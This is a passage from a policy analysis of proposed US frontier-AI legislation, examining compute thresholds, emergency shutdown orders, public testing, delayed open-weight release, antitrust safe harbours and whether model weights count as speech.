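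None of these is law. Members introduced both House bills on 23 July, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no step beyond referral to two committees by early September. In late August, one of the sponsors was still pressing for a committee vote and, after the break-in at Hugging Face, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Both House bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them by then. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

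| Proposal | Start-up after training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A public report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours | The same, plus a safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, fees and a licensed outside verifier |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | The ability to throttle or shut down its models, and incident reports within 15 days |
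| Senate draft | Probably none, unless its model is among the most advanced | A duty to design against catastrophic risks, and possible blocking of a release |
| Safe harbour | None | Regular open-weight releases, if it wants the legal protection |

### Duties that grow with the company

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer reaches the middle tier only if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For the top tier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A large lab pays for audits and verifiers while a start-up writes a report, so compliance costs largely rise with a developer's size. The penalties are less carefully scaled, since a developer of any size could owe up to $1 million a day for a missing report. A start-up with $20 million in annual revenue could owe a full year's revenue for a report that is twenty days late.

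Exemptions give companies a reason to structure themselves to qualify. The bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending, so the lab couldn't escape by moving its best model into a small subsidiary. But a company that had raised and spent $5 billion while selling almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, because leaving that tier requires meeting both the revenue and spending conditions. A developer could also reduce the training its model needs by distilling it from a larger one, since the bill doesn't expressly count the larger model's computing toward the smaller model's total.

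An open-weight developer could comply with most of the bill, because it can publish the required report with the weights and the security duty covers only "nonpublic" weights. Two passages need revision, though. A developer must report "unauthorized" modification of its weights within 72 hours of learning of it. If its licence forbids users to remove safeguards, every uncensored copy that turns up online might count. The bill also disregards dangerous information that is publicly available elsewhere, unless the other source is a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't point out that K3 already gives the same answer, although a study of marginal risk would take K3's answer into account.

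Officials would still have a lot of discretion. The bill gives a new under secretary at the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about that for almost any strong open model. If the department required every framework to include a way to withdraw a model, it would bring back the ban on open weights that the bill avoids. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence saying that no requirement may depend on controlling copies in other people's hands. The department would at least have to invite public comment before setting its requirements, which it didn't do before sending its letter to Anthropic in June.

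The thresholds will also become outdated. As chips get cheaper, more small companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and as training methods improve, dangerous models may need fewer. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ model would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in two years. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That protects newcomers from gradually expanding regulation, but it makes the law less able over time to cover the models it is meant to cover. A threshold based on tested abilities would stay useful longer, though somebody would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it.

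### What a shutdown order could reach

Shutdown requirements usually cause problems for open-weight models, but the Kill Switch Act does not cover a developer that only uploads files. It applies to a company only if it operates a model, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The model must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and non-commercial services are exempt. The bill's co-author Ted Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called a "difficult problem" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

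He is right about developers that only publish, but the text is less clear about a company that both publishes and hosts a model. Suppose Amazon earned $500 million from hosting Ergo. It would then have to be able to "terminate user access" to the model. If this means access through Amazon's service, Amazon can comply by switching off its servers. If it means access anywhere, Amazon can't comply once the weights are published, and might not publish the next version. The bill also requires the Department of Homeland Security to revise the definitions of covered companies and models every year, and to consider how developers make weights available, so the treatment of open weights could change without another vote in Congress.

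The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would apply more broadly. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. Unless it provided otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned or merged versions of the model, and new models trained largely on the original model's outputs.

If the start-up received such an order after publishing, it would have to delete its files and stop its service. A repository that distributes the files on its behalf would probably have to remove them too. A hosting company that had downloaded the weights earlier and had no dealings with the start-up doesn't seem to be bound, even though the order covers the model it runs. But few American hosts would want to rely on that reading, because violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and prison if they are wilful. The order would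 therefore cut off most ordinary customers, but not people running the model abroad or on private machines, and nothing in the bill clearly protects a developer from blame for the copies that remain.

### Time limits and courts

The same bill would improve on the improvised powers the government used in June. An order based on a preliminary judgment would last at most 45 days. A longer order would require written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. The developer could request a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, which is the sponsors' own account, describes this process as the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

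Those limits are looser than they look. Courts could not review a preliminary order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear constitutional claims against the law itself. A developer that immediately asked for a hearing could still wait 30 days for a decision and another seven for the order to lapse. Fable 5 was offline for nineteen days, so the entire episode would have fitted within that wait. The Secretary would have to send preliminary orders to Congress within three days but would not have to publish them. An official could also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as a foreign-policy concern, because the exclusivity clause covers only imminent catastrophic risk.

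The Senate draft would let officials act before a release. For open weights, this is a better safety measure than acting afterward, but a greater threat to competition. According to Stan, a company could challenge a block in federal court, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A closed lab's steps could include monitoring its users, but an open-weight developer could meet the requirement only if steps taken before publication, such as filtering the training data, counted.

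### Tests at public expense

Government testing would remove some of the cost and uncertainty. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Public bodies can examine an open model before its weights are published, as the British and American institutes did with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July.

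To test a model thoroughly, an agency would need to fine-tune it as an attacker might and measure what it could then do. If each test cost $2 million and the agency tested 50 models a year, the total would be $100 million, less than a third of the lowest estimate of what losing open models would have cost customers in 2025.

However, public testing creates a queue. If developers submitted 60 models a year to an agency that could test 50, 20 would be waiting after two years, and a new model would wait nearly five months, by which time many users would want something newer. Whoever set the queue's order would have much of the power of a licensing board. A fixed deadline would limit that power, as would a quick first test that cleared models no stronger than those already public.

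AI Frontiers suggests a lighter version, in which frontier developers get an outside evaluation, share it with government institutes and record their reasons for releasing the model. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, so officials would have almost no discretion, but they also could not stop a reckless company.

Release rules are often proposed alongside public computing, which is meant to help universities and small firms catch up. SB 53 provides for a group to plan a public computing cluster, called CalCompute, if the state funds it. A cluster with 10,000 of the chips assumed earlier would need all its capacity for about 290 days to train one model with 10²⁶ operations. It could support many fine-tuning projects and safety tests, but it would not produce a challenger to the incumbent labs.

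### Release after a delay

A compromise would let developers sell a model as a service first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did voluntarily with K3.1 Pro. AI Frontiers makes the usual objection that this keeps open models permanently behind closed ones. OpenAI, for example, released its open gpt-oss model two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5.

How far behind they stay depends on when the clock starts. Let *g* be the number of months by which an open-weight developer trails the closed labs, and *d* the required delay. If the clock starts when the developer finishes its own model, the public gets the weights

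*g* + *d*

months after the first closed model of that ability. If it starts when anyone first offers a model of that ability, the gap is only

max(*g*, *d*)

If open weights already lag by four months and the required delay is six, they end up ten months behind under the first rule and six months behind under the second. A developer that already trails by six months wouldn't have to wait under the second rule. That rule would still give defenders two months more than the four-month lag alone, which at the rate of repair in the earlier example would cut the share of systems still exposed from 41 to 26 per cent.

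The second rule seems clearly better for competition, but someone has to decide when two models are equally capable, and an official could interpret that standard too loosely. A delay of months also does little to reduce biological threats. The delay should end once a comparable foreign model is available for download.

### A safe harbour in exchange for weights

Leading labs have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes requiring any lab that claims this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Hosting companies could then compete to run those models.

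Unlike the other proposals, this one would add to the supply of open weights. It is voluntary, it costs the start-up nothing directly, and a lab can plainly do it. A fixed schedule would also help companies that now build on a model without knowing whether another will follow.

It could still leave the incumbents in a strong position. They would presumably keep their best models closed and publish whatever hurt their sales least, unless the law defined "capable" strictly. Free models from the richest labs might also take users from independent open-weight developers, leaving customers reliant on the incumbents for open models as well as closed ones. Companies that meet under the antitrust protection to discuss stolen models could also start discussing prices or release dates, so Congress would need to limit the protection to security matters and let it expire.

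### Are weights speech?

Requiring a licence to publish weights would face a constitutional challenge if weights count as speech, because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission to speak. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether they do. People publish weights to share knowledge, researchers study them, and courts have treated ordinary source code as speech. But nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers, and most people download weights to make a machine do something.

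Courts might well take a middle position. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, because the order targeted what the program did. Nobel and colleagues cite the case as an earlier attempt to ban a narrow kind of code. By that reasoning, courts could uphold a limit on models that help people make viruses if it didn't restrict much more than necessary. A limit on models that give unwelcome political answers would be far harder to defend.

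Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whatever the courts decide about weights. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that approved films. The Court held that a censor must grant permission or go to court within a short, fixed time, that the court must rule promptly, and that the censor must prove its case. The appeals judges who sided with Daniel Bernstein in 1999 objected that the encryption rules lacked such safeguards. These safeguards would also matter for competition, since long waits hurt small developers most.

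Neither House bill would fully meet that standard if it applied. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has to sue, and a judge could overturn a final order only if it were arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under the Kill Switch Act, an appeal fails if officials don't answer it within five days, and the developer must then go to court. Letting developers publish when the government misses its deadline would protect newcomers better. That default is riskier for open weights than for closed models, because an overworked agency couldn't undo the release. It makes most sense for models that resemble ones already in circulation, and a judge could grant more time for a model with a new and dangerous ability.

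Such an order might end the way one against a magazine did in 1979. In March of that year, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published much the same information.
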